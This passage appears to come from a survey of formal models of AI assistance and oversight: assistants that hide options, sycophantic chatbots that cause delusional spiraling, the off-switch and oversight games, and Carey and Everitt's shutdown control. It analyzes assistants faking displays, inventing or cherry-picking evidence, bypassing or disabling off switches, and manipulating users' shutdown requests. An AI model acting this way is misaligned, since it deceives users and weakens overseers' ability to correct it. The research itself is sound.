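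### Hiding options to pass on knowledge

An assistant that fully shares the person's reward may still do better by hiding things from her if it knows something she doesn't. Suppose she wants to install one of ten versions of CUDA. A list shows her which versions are available, but only the assistant knows which are compatible with her other software. It can't send her a message and can only remove versions from the list. Her reward is 1 if she installs an available, compatible version and 0 otherwise.

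If the list contains six versions and two are compatible, she succeeds a third of the time when she picks from the full list. If the assistant removes the other four, she always succeeds. The assistant has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 actions, and all except showing the full list are observation-interfering. Every best pair of policies in this game includes some of those actions. The person doesn't have to decode anything because she just picks a version she sees.

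If the person knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn from the shorter list which versions will work, which she couldn't have learned from the full list. Filtering the list therefore doesn't contradict the rule that information never hurts, though it seems to. For this reason, Emmons and colleagues also define interference for whole policies. A policy interferes if, on some turn, another way of choosing actions would have had the same effects but made her observation more informative, given that she knows how the assistant chooses. Filtering the list isn't interference in this sense, but inaction sometimes is. If the assistant knows that a door is locked and she can see whether it tries the door, then not trying counts as interference, because she would have learned about the lock from the failed attempt.

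Every game of this kind has a best pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere with what the person observes. The proof selects, from the best policies for each turn, one that leaves the person with the least uncertainty about the state. If a more informative policy with the same effects existed, the person could garble its signal herself and do equally well, so that policy would have been among the candidates and selected instead.

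This is more reassuring if she knows the filtering policy. If she doesn't, she will still install a version that works, but she will wrongly conclude that the missing versions are unavailable. That could matter later if she changes her other software.

The assistant also doesn't need to filter if it can tell her in messages everything it has observed. At least one best pair of policies then contains no interfering actions, and she can take what she sees at face value. The theorem assumes that messages take no time or effort to read and that she understands them. Emmons and colleagues doubt that either assumption holds reliably in practice. A list of six versions with a note on each, for instance, takes longer to read than a list of two.

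### Hiding options to learn a preference

The assistant may also interfere to find out what the person wants. In another of their examples, she picks one of two computers on a shared cluster. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about whether a CPU comes from AMD or Intel. Getting the kind she likes is worth 1 on this job. Later the assistant will choose between a GPU and a CPU computer for her, and the right choice will be worth 10. If both computers now have CPUs, the assistant can make one look like a GPU computer to learn which type she prefers.

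Suppose her two preferences are independent and each is equally likely to go either way. If the assistant shows her the truth, she gets the brand she likes, but it learns nothing about her GPU preference and later guesses correctly half the time, for an expected total of 1 + 5 = 6. If it shows her a false choice between a GPU and a CPU, she gets her favorite brand only half the time but reveals the preference that matters more, for an expected total of 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

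The false display is interference both as an action and as a policy. She and the assistant could also earn 10.5 without it if, when shown two CPU computers, she picked the left one to mean "I prefer GPUs" and the right one to mean the opposite. But they would have to agree on this code in advance, and she would have to ignore which computer she likes better. If she instead picks the one she likes better, every best pair of policies includes interference, even if the assistant can send her messages.

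Letting the person send messages to the assistant solves the problem. Emmons and colleagues prove that when the two can communicate freely in both directions, there is always a best pair of strategies in which she takes her observations at face value and chooses what she likes, while the assistant hides nothing. They are more interested in assistants that make many decisions and would be a nuisance if they asked about each one. Even for such an assistant, one question about GPUs would cover many jobs, so the case for a false display looks weak unless asking is impossible.

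### Hiding details to make a choice easier

In the last example, neither player has private information, and the problem is that the person chooses noisily. She has to run a command with one of two settings. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which tells her only which setting is better. If she sees only the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4 on average.

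If she follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the expected values are

Manual: ½ × 7 × e⁷/(e⁷ + 1) + ½ × 1 × e/(e + 1) ≈ 3.86

Summary: 4 × e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.93

With the manual, she picks the wrong setting 27% of the time when the better one is worth only 1 more than the other. With the summary, the difference always looks like 4, so she picks the wrong one less than 2% of the time.

The result depends on β. At β = 0.5 the manual is better (3.71 versus 3.52), and the two are equal at a β of about 0.77. Emmons and colleagues show that extra information never lowers the expected value if β is small enough. When choices are nearly random, the chance of choosing correctly rises roughly in proportion to the gap in value between the options, so knowing when a lot is at stake helps her. For large enough β, their proof gives the opposite result, provided the information concerns only how much better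 the best option is and not which option is best.

This reason for interfering disappears if she always chooses the better option, because the theorem about assistants without private information then applies. Better communication wouldn't remove this reason, since she already learns everything from the manual.

It is also the least convincing of the three reasons. Emmons and colleagues suggest that a long manual is easier to misinterpret, but the calculation doesn't include length. Under the Boltzmann rule, someone who has read the manual and knows which setting is better still chooses the other one 27% of the time when the gap is small. People do misread long documents, but modeling that would require a different choice rule.

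### A trade-off between two people's knowledge

Hiding an option can convey information the assistant has while destroying information the person has. Emmons and colleagues simulated this with a choice among five products. Each product has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The person sees one quality of every product. The assistant sees the other quality of some products and hides a fixed number of products from her. She chooses from the rest by the Boltzmann rule, using only the quality she can see. The assistant does best to hide the products that score lowest on the other quality, counting any score it hasn't seen as 0.5.

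They ran 30,000 trials for each setting. When the assistant saw two of the qualities and β was 0.01, it did best to hide four products, which amounts to choosing for her. If her choice is completely random, hiding four raises the average value from 1.00 to 1.21. For a person at the other extreme, who always picks the highest quality she can see, we can calculate the averages exactly:

| Products hidden | Assistant sees no qualities | Assistant sees two | Assistant sees all five |
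|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

An assistant with no private information can only do harm by hiding products. If it sees two qualities, hiding one product helps, but by less than 0.02. Hiding helps substantially only when the assistant knows a good deal that the person doesn't, or when she chooses badly. The model somewhat understates the value of hiding because it requires the assistant to hide the same number of products every time, while a real assistant could choose to hide a product only when it knew that product was poor.

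### An assistant that agrees with its user

In all of these examples the assistant acts for the person's benefit, and she can stay calibrated if she knows its policy. The danger is greater when she is wrong about the policy. For example, many chatbots tend to agree with their users, which is called sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In the worst cases, people leave long conversations certain of outlandish beliefs, which researchers call delusional spiraling.

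*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a conversation between a user and a sycophantic chatbot. Suppose the user wonders whether a supplement improves sleep. It has no effect, but she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it works. Each study has a 60% chance of giving the right answer. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

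1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random from her current belief. If she is 70% sure that the supplement works, she says that it works 70% of the time.
2. The assistant looks at two new studies, which she can't see.
3. The assistant tells her the result of one study. With probability λ, the sycophancy rate, it reports whatever will most increase her confidence in the opinion she has just stated, and it may invent the result. Otherwise it picks one of the two studies at random and reports it truthfully.
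4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

A naive user assumes that every report is honest. Each report that the supplement works multiplies her odds that it does by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each report that it doesn't divides them by 1.5. She becomes more than 99% certain of the false claim that the supplement works once she has heard twelve more reports for it than against it. With an honest assistant, the probability that this ever happens is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%.

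A sycophantic assistant gives her early opinions much more influence. If she first says that the supplement works, the assistant agrees and her belief rises to 60%. She is then more likely to say it again, and a second agreement raises her belief to 69%. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each sycophancy rate and found that sycophancy made such spirals more common. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, repeated the simulation with 50 rounds. At λ = 0.8, 44.5% of naive users ended up at least 99% sure of the false claim, compared with 50.6% at λ = 1. We should expect about half at λ = 1, because the reports no longer depend on the studies and she is as likely to become certain of the falsehood as of the truth.

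Preventing the assistant from inventing results reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the assistant can still choose which of two true results to mention. Both studies are right 36% of the time. If she wrongly says that the supplement works, a fully sycophantic assistant can find a study that supports her the other 64% of the time, while an honest assistant would report one only 40% of the time. If she correctly says that it doesn't work, the sycophantic assistant can support her 84% of the time. If b is her current belief in the truth, the next report is correct with probability 0.84b + 0.36(1 − b). This is below one half when b is below about 29%, which happens once she has heard three more misleading reports than correct ones. From then on, the true results she hears will tend to move her further from the truth. In the simulations, the factual assistant caused significantly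 more spirals than an honest one even at λ = 0.1.

*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) describes a similar trap without using Bayes' rule. In its model, the user's opinion has two stable states, one of them delusional. Strong enough evidence from outside the conversation can move her back from the delusional state.

### A user who expects flattery

Chandra and colleagues also model an informed user, who at first considers every sycophancy rate λ from 0 to 1 equally likely. She knows how a sycophantic assistant chooses its reports, so a run of reports that agree with whatever she says is evidence of a high λ. In each round she updates her beliefs about λ and about the supplement together.

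On average, these users learn roughly how sycophantic the assistant is. If λ is high, they stop relying on the assistant, and their belief about the supplement stays near 50%. If λ is low, they grow more confident of the truth. They spiral far less often than naive users, but still significantly more often than the honest baseline for λ between 0.1 and 0.5. The rate declines from λ = 0.6 upwards, where the flattery becomes easy to detect. For informed users, a factual assistant causes more spirals than one that invents results, which Chandra and colleagues suspect is because selective truth leaves fewer statistical traces.

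The calibration results limit how large this effect can be. If λ is equally likely to take any value, the informed user has a correct prior over the assistant's policy. To reach 99% certainty in the false claim from even odds, she has to hear reports that would be 99 times as probable if the claim were true. Averaged over λ, that can happen in at most one conversation in 99. Konigsberg found rates below 0.2% for informed users at every λ tested, but 800 to 1,500 trials per setting could easily have been too few to detect the small increases that appeared with 10,000 trials.

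The "ideal Bayesians" who spiral in large numbers update correctly, but they start with a false assumption about the assistant and never question it, so no amount of updating can fix it. Small rates still matter with enough users. Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. A real user's prior may also be wrong in ways that the model excludes. For example, she might expect open flattery but not selective reporting.

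Konigsberg also has each user talk for ten rounds with a friend who assumes she is an honest informant. If the user's assistant was fully sycophantic rather than honest, the friend's average belief in the truth is 11.4 percentage points lower when the user is naive and 9.8 points lower when she is informed. Konigsberg concludes that vigilance protects the user but does little to protect the people she talks to, because they can't detect the bias in her moderate beliefs.

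A simpler explanation of the numbers is that at λ = 1 the reports don't depend on the truth, so the friends of both kinds of user end up at 50% on average. Informed users have learned nothing from the reports, so they have nothing to pass on. About half of the naive users pass on a false belief they are certain of, and the rest pass on a true one, so only naive users strongly mislead many of their friends.

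### Growing certain without learning

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) uses a slightly different model. The user has seen data d₀ and draws a hypothesis h* from her belief p(h | d₀). She tells the assistant h*, and it responds with an example d₁ drawn as if h* were true. She treats the example as independent evidence about the world.

On average, her belief doesn't move at all. The probability that she sees d₁ is Σ p(d₁ | h*) p(h* | d₀), summed over the hypotheses she might have stated. That sum is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel when we average over the examples:

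Σ [p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σ p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀)] × Σ p(d₁ | h*) p(h* | d₀) = Σ p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) = p(h | d₀)

where the outermost sum on each side runs over d₁. In the supplement example, suppose that she is 70% sure it works. The assistant gives her a favorable study with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, which raises her belief to 78%. Otherwise her belief falls to 61%. The average is still 70%.

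If an individual user starts at 70% and states a fresh opinion each round, however, the examples keep moving her belief until it settles near 0% or 100%. Among many such users, about 70% end up certain that the supplement works and 30% certain that it doesn't. Their average belief is still about 70%, so as a group they have learned nothing about whether it works.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, they stated a guess and rated their confidence in it, and a chatbot gave them another sequence that was supposed to fit the rule.

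| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about how to choose (GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Someone who guessed "goes up by two" might see 8, 10, 12, which fits both her guess and the real rule. As with the factual assistant, a true example can mislead someone who doesn't know how the chatbot chose it.

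The comparison with random sequences is the most striking, but it was exploratory, and more people dropped out of the random-sequence group. About 16% of that group gave no final confidence rating, against 2% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. The difference in discovery between sequences that fit a guess and sequences that contradicted it wasn't statistically significant. The task was also only three rounds of a number puzzle, so the results may not apply to beliefs that people care about.

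### What happens in real conversations

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) fits a model of mutual influence to chat logs that contain many delusions, often about the chatbot being sentient. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs. A model in which each side influences the other fitted the logs significantly better than one in which the chatbot has no influence on the user. This supports the feedback loop in the Bayesian models. We can't estimate from these logs how often ordinary conversations follow this pattern, and a better fit is weaker evidence of causation than an experiment.

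The largest experiment suggests the opposite. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of thirty, including investments, forecasts and gifts to strangers. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then chatted with an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one, or neither before making their final choice.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Yet talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. It also made people more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. The more sycophantic chatbot weakened the convergence but didn't push people further apart than no chat at all. Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82.3% had expected the ordinary chatbot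 to drive people apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery. They found that its sycophancy was about average compared with 54 other models, and that newer models weren't becoming steadily more sycophantic.

The Bayesian models are consistent with this result. A mildly sycophantic assistant still passes on a good deal of honest evidence, and in Konigsberg's simulation the rate of spirals was close to zero at low λ. The simulated conversations also ran for 50 or 100 rounds on a single question, while participants in the experiment moved on to a new decision after each chat. An average over 1,500 people also can't rule out rare harm. If one user in a thousand spiraled, the sample would be expected to contain only one or two.

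## When the person can stop or correct the assistant

The simplest way for a person to stop an assistant that is about to do the wrong thing is an off switch. But an assistant pursuing almost any goal has a reason to disable the switch, because it can't reach the goal after being turned off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when an assistant would do better to leave the switch enabled.

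### The off-switch game

The assistant has a plan that is worth U to the person. She knows U, while the assistant has only a belief about it. The assistant moves first and can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or tell her the plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets the plan go ahead or presses the off switch. Being off is worth 0, and both parties receive the same payoff.

A rational person lets the plan go ahead when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. The assistant's three choices are therefore worth

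- carry out the plan: E[U]
- switch itself off: 0
- wait: E[max(U, 0)]

where E averages over the assistant's belief. Whatever U is, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so waiting is never worse than either alternative. It is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks that the plan might help and might also do harm.

Suppose an assistant has written a letter to a client and can either send it now or wait for the person to review it. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the letter is worth 10 to her and a 20% chance that it contains something she would never say and is worth −20. Sending the letter now is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. Waiting is worth 8, because she will stop the bad letter. Even if the assistant is 98% sure that the letter is good, waiting is worth 9.8 and sending it now is worth 9.4.

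Waiting helps only because her use of the switch depends on U. If a faulty cable cut the power half the time, regardless of the letter's contents, waiting would have an expected value of 2, and the assistant would do better to send the letter at once, for an expected value of 4.

### What the result assumes

The argument holds only if the person is rational and knows what the plan is worth, she and the assistant share a reward, and there is no penalty for getting her feedback. Rationality matters most when the assistant is confident. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the letter is good or bad. At 80% confidence, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which is more than 4 as long as she errs less than a third of the time. At 98% confidence, waiting is better only if she errs less than 4% of the time. An assistant that is completely sure of U should wait only if she never errs.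 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

They also solved the case of a person who follows the Boltzmann rule and an assistant whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Waiting is then worth more than the better of the other two choices by

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

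where π(U) is the probability that she lets the plan go ahead, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrules what the assistant would have done alone. The second term is what her corrections would cost if they had nothing to do with U. The first is the benefit of her being more likely to approve better plans. At β = 1 and μ = 1, waiting is worth only 0.87 if σ is 1, so the assistant should act and get 1. If σ is 3, waiting is worth 1.60.

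In a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an assistant that treated its evidence about a customer's wishes as noisier than it was had a stronger incentive to wait. But the assistant was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more steeply when it had more plans to choose from, since it also had to decide which one to propose.

Obedience can also lead to worse results. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Milli and colleagues' finding that when people aren't perfectly rational, an assistant that acts on their inferred preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions.

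If giving feedback burdens the person, the assistant should wait for it only when the expected gain outweighs the burden of interrupting her, as with the clarifying questions earlier. The game also assumes that her feedback is the assistant's only source of information about U. If the assistant could learn what she wants from her old letters, it might disable the switch, read them and decide for itself.

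The strongest assumption is that the person and the assistant share the same reward. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the result covers only an assistant that is already trying to maximize what the person values, and building one is an open problem.

### When the assistant knows something she doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything that the assistant knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption but kept her rational and kept the shared reward and free feedback. In their main example, she wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has some code that is either legacy or modern, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

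| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. Suppose the assistant always waits. If she has version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. If she has version 2.0, it is worth +2, so she lets it run. The average payoff is 1.

Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. She can then infer from a request that the code is modern, so she stops it on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0. The four payoffs are 3, −1, 0 and 5, which average 7/4. This is the only optimal pair of policies. The assistant bypasses a rational person half the time, and on version 2.0 it runs legacy code that she would have stopped if she had known about it.

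Garber and colleagues proved that if the assistant's observations tell the person nothing new about the state, there is a best pair of policies in which the assistant always waits for the person to decide. If the person's observations tell the assistant nothing new, there is a best pair in which it never waits. Neither result requires the person or the assistant to know the full state.

Enough communication has the same effect. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, it could always wait, and she would allow only the two good combinations, for an average of 2.

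Between these extremes, giving her more information can make the assistant defer less. In a second version of the game, her system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, the code is type A or type B, and all six combinations are equally likely.

| Her system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant's best policy is to wait every time. She allows the code on version 2.0 and stops it otherwise, for an average of 1. If she sees the full number and the assistant still always waits, she also allows the code on version 1.1, which raises the average to 7/6. But the assistant can do better by running code A immediately and waiting only with code B. When it waits, she knows that the code is B and stops it only on version 1.0, which raises the average to 4/3.

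The extra information made her answers about code B more valuable, and the assistant could benefit only by reserving its requests for code B. More information or more messages never lower the best average payoff, but they can make the assistant defer more or less often. In one family of examples, adding a single message changes the assistant from always waiting to almost never waiting.

These results hold even if the person infers nothing from the fact that the assistant asked. In the first file-deletion game, she would make the same choices, so the assistant would still run legacy code on its own. More information for such a person can lower the payoff, which gives the assistant a reason to keep her less informed.

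The assistant bypasses the person only when doing so raises her average payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that this can still be a problem because the payoff function may leave out some of what she wants. For example, she might care about being asked. They leave open how often real situations resemble their examples.

### Avoidable harm in a warehouse

In the file-deletion game, both parties know what each outcome is worth. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) makes the person's preference private as well. Its moves come from *The Oversight Game* (2025), which has no hidden preferences. The assistant proposes an action and either carries it out or asks the person. She can intervene only if it asks, and she then either trusts it or oversees it, which here means she can halt the action.

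A robot proposes to take an item from a high shelf quickly. Its sensors tell it whether the shelf is damaged, but the operator can't read them. She thinks there is a 0.30 chance of damage. The retrieval is worth +430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged, because the stack will probably topple. Her estimate of its value is

0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = 301 − 252 = +49.

She therefore trusts the robot, and would do so unless she thought the chance of damage was above 430/1,270, or about 0.34. Asking lowers the payoff by 100, so if the robot expects her to trust it, it has no reason to ask. When the shelf is damaged, the robot topples the stack, even though it knew about the hazard and she would have wanted it to stop.

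The robot is also uncertain about her preference. It assigns a 50% probability that she would halt a dangerous retrieval and 50% that she would accept the proposal despite the danger. If she treated a request as a warning, asking about a damaged shelf would save 840 half the time, for an average net gain of 420 − 100 = 320. Damage has a probability of 0.30, so the average gain per retrieval would be 96.

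A slightly more suspicious operator would avoid the problem. If she put the chance of damage at 0.35, she would halt any retrieval the robot asked about, so the robot would ask when the shelf was damaged and proceed when it was sound.

Tong's first remedy is to make requests credible. If both parties understand that the robot asks only about damaged shelves, she can infer from a request that the retrieval is worth −840, and her earlier estimate no longer matters. The robot should then ask about a damaged shelf whenever it thinks the chance that she would halt the retrieval is above 100/840, or about 0.12. This works only if the robot doesn't ask about sound shelves. If it asked about every retrieval, she would learn nothing from a request and her estimate would return to +49.

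Repeated rounds can also correct her estimate if the hazard persists. In the warehouse, one retrieval from a damaged shelf is enough. Even the mildest result, a normal pick followed by some instability, is twice as likely from a damaged shelf as from a sound one (10% against 5%), so it raises her estimate from 30% to 46%. But she learns this only after the robot has taken the risk, at an average loss of 840.

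Less obvious hazards take longer to discover. Let L be the distance in log-odds from her first estimate to her threshold, η the average evidence from one round on the same scale, and M the largest step toward the threshold that one outcome can cause. The expected number of rounds before her estimate crosses the threshold is between L/η and (L + M)/η. If the only sign were a small spill, which happened in 20% of retrievals from damaged shelves and 10% of those from sound ones, she would need between 4 and 20 rounds on average.

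Tong also considers an operator who reacts one round late. She trusts the robot the first time it asks about a damaged shelf, but then realizes what the request meant and halts the next retrieval. Asking in every hazardous round is still better than never asking if the robot assigns a probability above 0.12/γ, or about 0.13 when γ = 0.9, to her halting a dangerous retrieval. The best policy over many rounds, which might combine requests with learning from outcomes, is not yet known.

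### When no input changes the result

The operator could at least halt the retrieval once the robot asked. In the block-building game of *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the person can act on every turn but may still be unable to correct the robot.

The person and the robot have stacked one block on another and will each add one more. She wants either a low shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect block loses 1. She moves first, and the robot's prior probability that she wants the low shape is b.

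A literal robot assumes that she builds as if she were alone. If she wants the low shape, she has to use the side. If she wants the tall shape, either position is correct, so she uses the side half the time. When the robot sees a side block, its belief in the low shape becomes

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b).

This is below one half whenever b is below 1/3. If b is 0.25, for instance, a side block raises the belief only to 0.40, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If she puts her block on top, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and adds a block at the side, so she gets the tall shape in this case too.

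The formula already assumes that she never makes mistakes, so a higher β wouldn't help. More generally, suppose an input is one of k best inputs for her goal and one of m best inputs for another, where k is no larger than m. The literal robot's belief in her goal can't rise above mb/(mb + k(1 − b)).

### Four levels of reasoning

The proposed solution has the robot work through four models in order:

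1. A person who builds as if she were alone.
2. A literal robot that expects this person and responds to its updated belief by the Boltzmann rule.
3. A teaching person who expects the literal robot and chooses the block that leads to the best total after its response.
4. A pragmatic robot that expects the teaching person and makes the best response to what her block reveals.

Take b = 0.25 and let the literal robot's β be 1. After a side block, it adds another side block 40% of the time. After a block on top, it adds a second one on top 12% of the time, by mistake. The teaching person's choices are then worth

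| She wants | Side block | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| The low shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| The tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

She now has a different best input for each shape. If the pragmatic robot assumes that she reliably picks the better input, it becomes certain after seeing a side block that she wants the low shape, and it adds another side block. This works for any prior between 0 and 1.

This example depends on the literal robot making mistakes. If it always made its best response, both inputs would be worth 0 to a person who wanted the low shape and 2 to a person who wanted the tall one, so neither would have a reason to prefer one input over the other.

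The differences can be very small, and the robot has to assume she is rational enough to act on them. With b = 0.25, a side block makes the low shape more likely than not only if the robot assumes her β is above about 1.65. This threshold rises to about 270 if b is 0.01, and to about 100,000 if the imagined literal robot is also more careful, with a β of 5. When the prior is below 1/3, the threshold grows exponentially with the literal robot's β. It also grows without limit as the literal robot's β approaches 0, because the literal robot then hardly responds to what she does.

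Nobody has a β of 100,000, but a real user wouldn't have to make these calculations. The robot's designer chooses the literal robot's β, and the user only has to learn that a block on the side means the low shape and a block on top means the tall one.

If she doesn't know this convention, the pragmatic robot can make things worse. With b = 0.25 and robots that always make their best response, the average payoffs are

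| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person who builds as if alone | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Person who uses the convention | 1.5 | 2 |

Milli and Dragan's theorem predicts this order, with the worst result when a robot mistakes ordinary building for teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* still favors the pragmatic robot because that robot responds more to what the person does. The literal robot averages 1.5 because it always satisfies the 75% of people who want the tall shape. The other 25% can't get the low shape whatever they do, so the literal robot is a reasonable default only if people can override it in some other way.

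One step of this reasoning solves the whole game if the game is action-separable. In such a game, each goal has at least one input that the teaching person prefers for that goal and for no other. When she uses that input, the pair does as well as if the robot had known her goal from the start. No pair of policies can do better, so the solution is optimal however long the game lasts.

The work needed to find it grows only with the number of goals times the number of inputs times the number of actions. With ten of each, that is about 1,000 combinations, compared with 10²⁰ pairs of policies. But many games aren't action-separable. A game with more goals than inputs can't be, because each goal needs its own input. The paperclip game isn't action-separable either, because the person with θ = 0.49 gave up 0.02 to teach.

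### Defining control without assuming a goal

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines what it means for a person to control shutdown, whatever the assistant's goal. It uses causal models, which show what would happen if we forced a variable to take some value. H = 0 means that the person asks the assistant to shut down, and do(H = 0) means that we force her to ask, even if she otherwise wouldn't.

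In their example, a chatbot's user is equally likely to enjoy or dislike the conversation. Continuing is worth 1 to her if she enjoys it and −1 if she dislikes it, and ending it is worth 0. If the chatbot doesn't manipulate her, she asks to stop exactly when she dislikes the conversation, but it can manipulate her into asking for the opposite. One policy never manipulates her and does what she asks, while another manipulates her and does the opposite of what she asks. Both end the conversation exactly when she dislikes it, so both are worth 1/2 on average, but she is in control only under the first.

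Carey and Everitt distinguish the two policies with three conditions:

- **Obedience.** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where S = 0 means that the assistant has shut down, along with any other agents it has created.
- **Vigilance.** She asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she should expect continuing to be worse than stopping.
- **Caution.** E[U given shutdown] ≥ 0, so the assistant hasn't made itself so indispensable that stopping it would do harm.

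They call a policy that meets all three conditions shutdown instructable, and prove that it is worth at least 0 to her on average. If continuing is worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks the assistant to stop, and an obedient assistant does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The policy is therefore worth at least as much as always stopping, which is worth at least 0 by the caution condition.

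Another test of control is whether the assistant would still serve her at least as well as shutting down if her wishes changed and her requests changed with them. Carey and Everitt prove that an assistant passes this test, for every change that leaves her vigilant, exactly when it is obedient and ensures her vigilance. The manipulative chatbot fails because the conversation would be worth −1 to her if she wanted only for it to obey her.

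An assistant that maximizes the person's reward in an assistance game may not obey her shutdown requests. It may meet only a weaker condition, shutdown alignment, which requires it to stop when stopping is better for her. It meets this condition if it knows her preference and everything else she knows, it can control its own shutdown, and she never asks for shutdown unnecessarily. It obeys the requests that actually arise if it is cautious, controls its own shutdown, doesn't always shut down, and stays uncertain enough that any request might be right. As in the off-switch game, an assistant that already knows what she wants doesn't need to listen to her.

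By these definitions, the best assistant in the file-deletion game isn't obedient, because the off switch has no effect when the assistant runs legacy code without asking. The warehouse operator who trusts the robot counts as vigilant, since she expects +49 based on what she knows. If asking had no penalty, a robot could ask her about every retrieval, obey her answers and never mention the damaged shelf. It would meet all three conditions and still topple the stack, because the guarantee covers only her average result, which would be +49.

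The definitions also cover only requests to stop. The person who wanted the low shape could use an off switch to stop the literal robot from building the tall one, but her stack would be unfinished.

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximizes any chosen reward subject to the three conditions. But vigilance and caution depend on the person's true preferences, and an assistant that could check those two conditions exactly would hardly need her instructions. Obedience doesn't depend on her preferences, and *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to add it to any goal, though whether the other two conditions are met still depends on the goal. Even obedience requires a definition of shutdown, which is harder to give for a system that runs an electricity network or has passed its work to other agents.

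## Which outputs a user can reach by prompting

An off switch only lets a person stop the assistant. Usually she wants something more specific, such as a short, friendly letter that mentions the deadline, and she has to get it by writing a prompt. Control theory, which studies how to steer a system through its inputs, has definitions that fit this problem. Cheng and colleagues apply them to language models and image generators.

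### A dialogue as a control system

In this model, the state is the text of the conversation and the inputs are the user's prompts. The assistant's policy turns each prompt into a reply, and a function called the readout turns the reply into a measured output. The readout might count words or use a separate neural network to score formality between 0 and 1.

Starting from an opening text s₀, the reachable set after t turns is

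R(s₀, t) = {q : some prompts u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ lead to a t-th reply that measures q}

The controllable set contains the measured outputs that are reachable from every opening. A looser version allows an output to be unreachable from up to a share α of the openings. Suppose there are four openings, and replies of two, three, five and eight words are each reachable from three of them, though not always the same three. Every other length is reachable from fewer. No length is then controllable in the strict sense, but at α = 0.25 the controllable set is {2, 3, 5, 8}. The opening matters to a user because a length she can get only in a fresh chat doesn't help her in the middle of a long one.

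Text complicates these definitions because a language model picks each token, a word or part of a word, from a finite vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token replies, and so at most 2.5 billion formality scores for them. For any maximum length, the possible scores are separate points with gaps between them, so there may be no reply that scores exactly one third. Some standard methods in control theory would draw an interval around the observed scores and count all the gaps as reachable. Cheng and colleagues instead divide the scale into bins. With a tolerance of 0.1, formality has ten bins, and any score inside a bin counts as reaching it.

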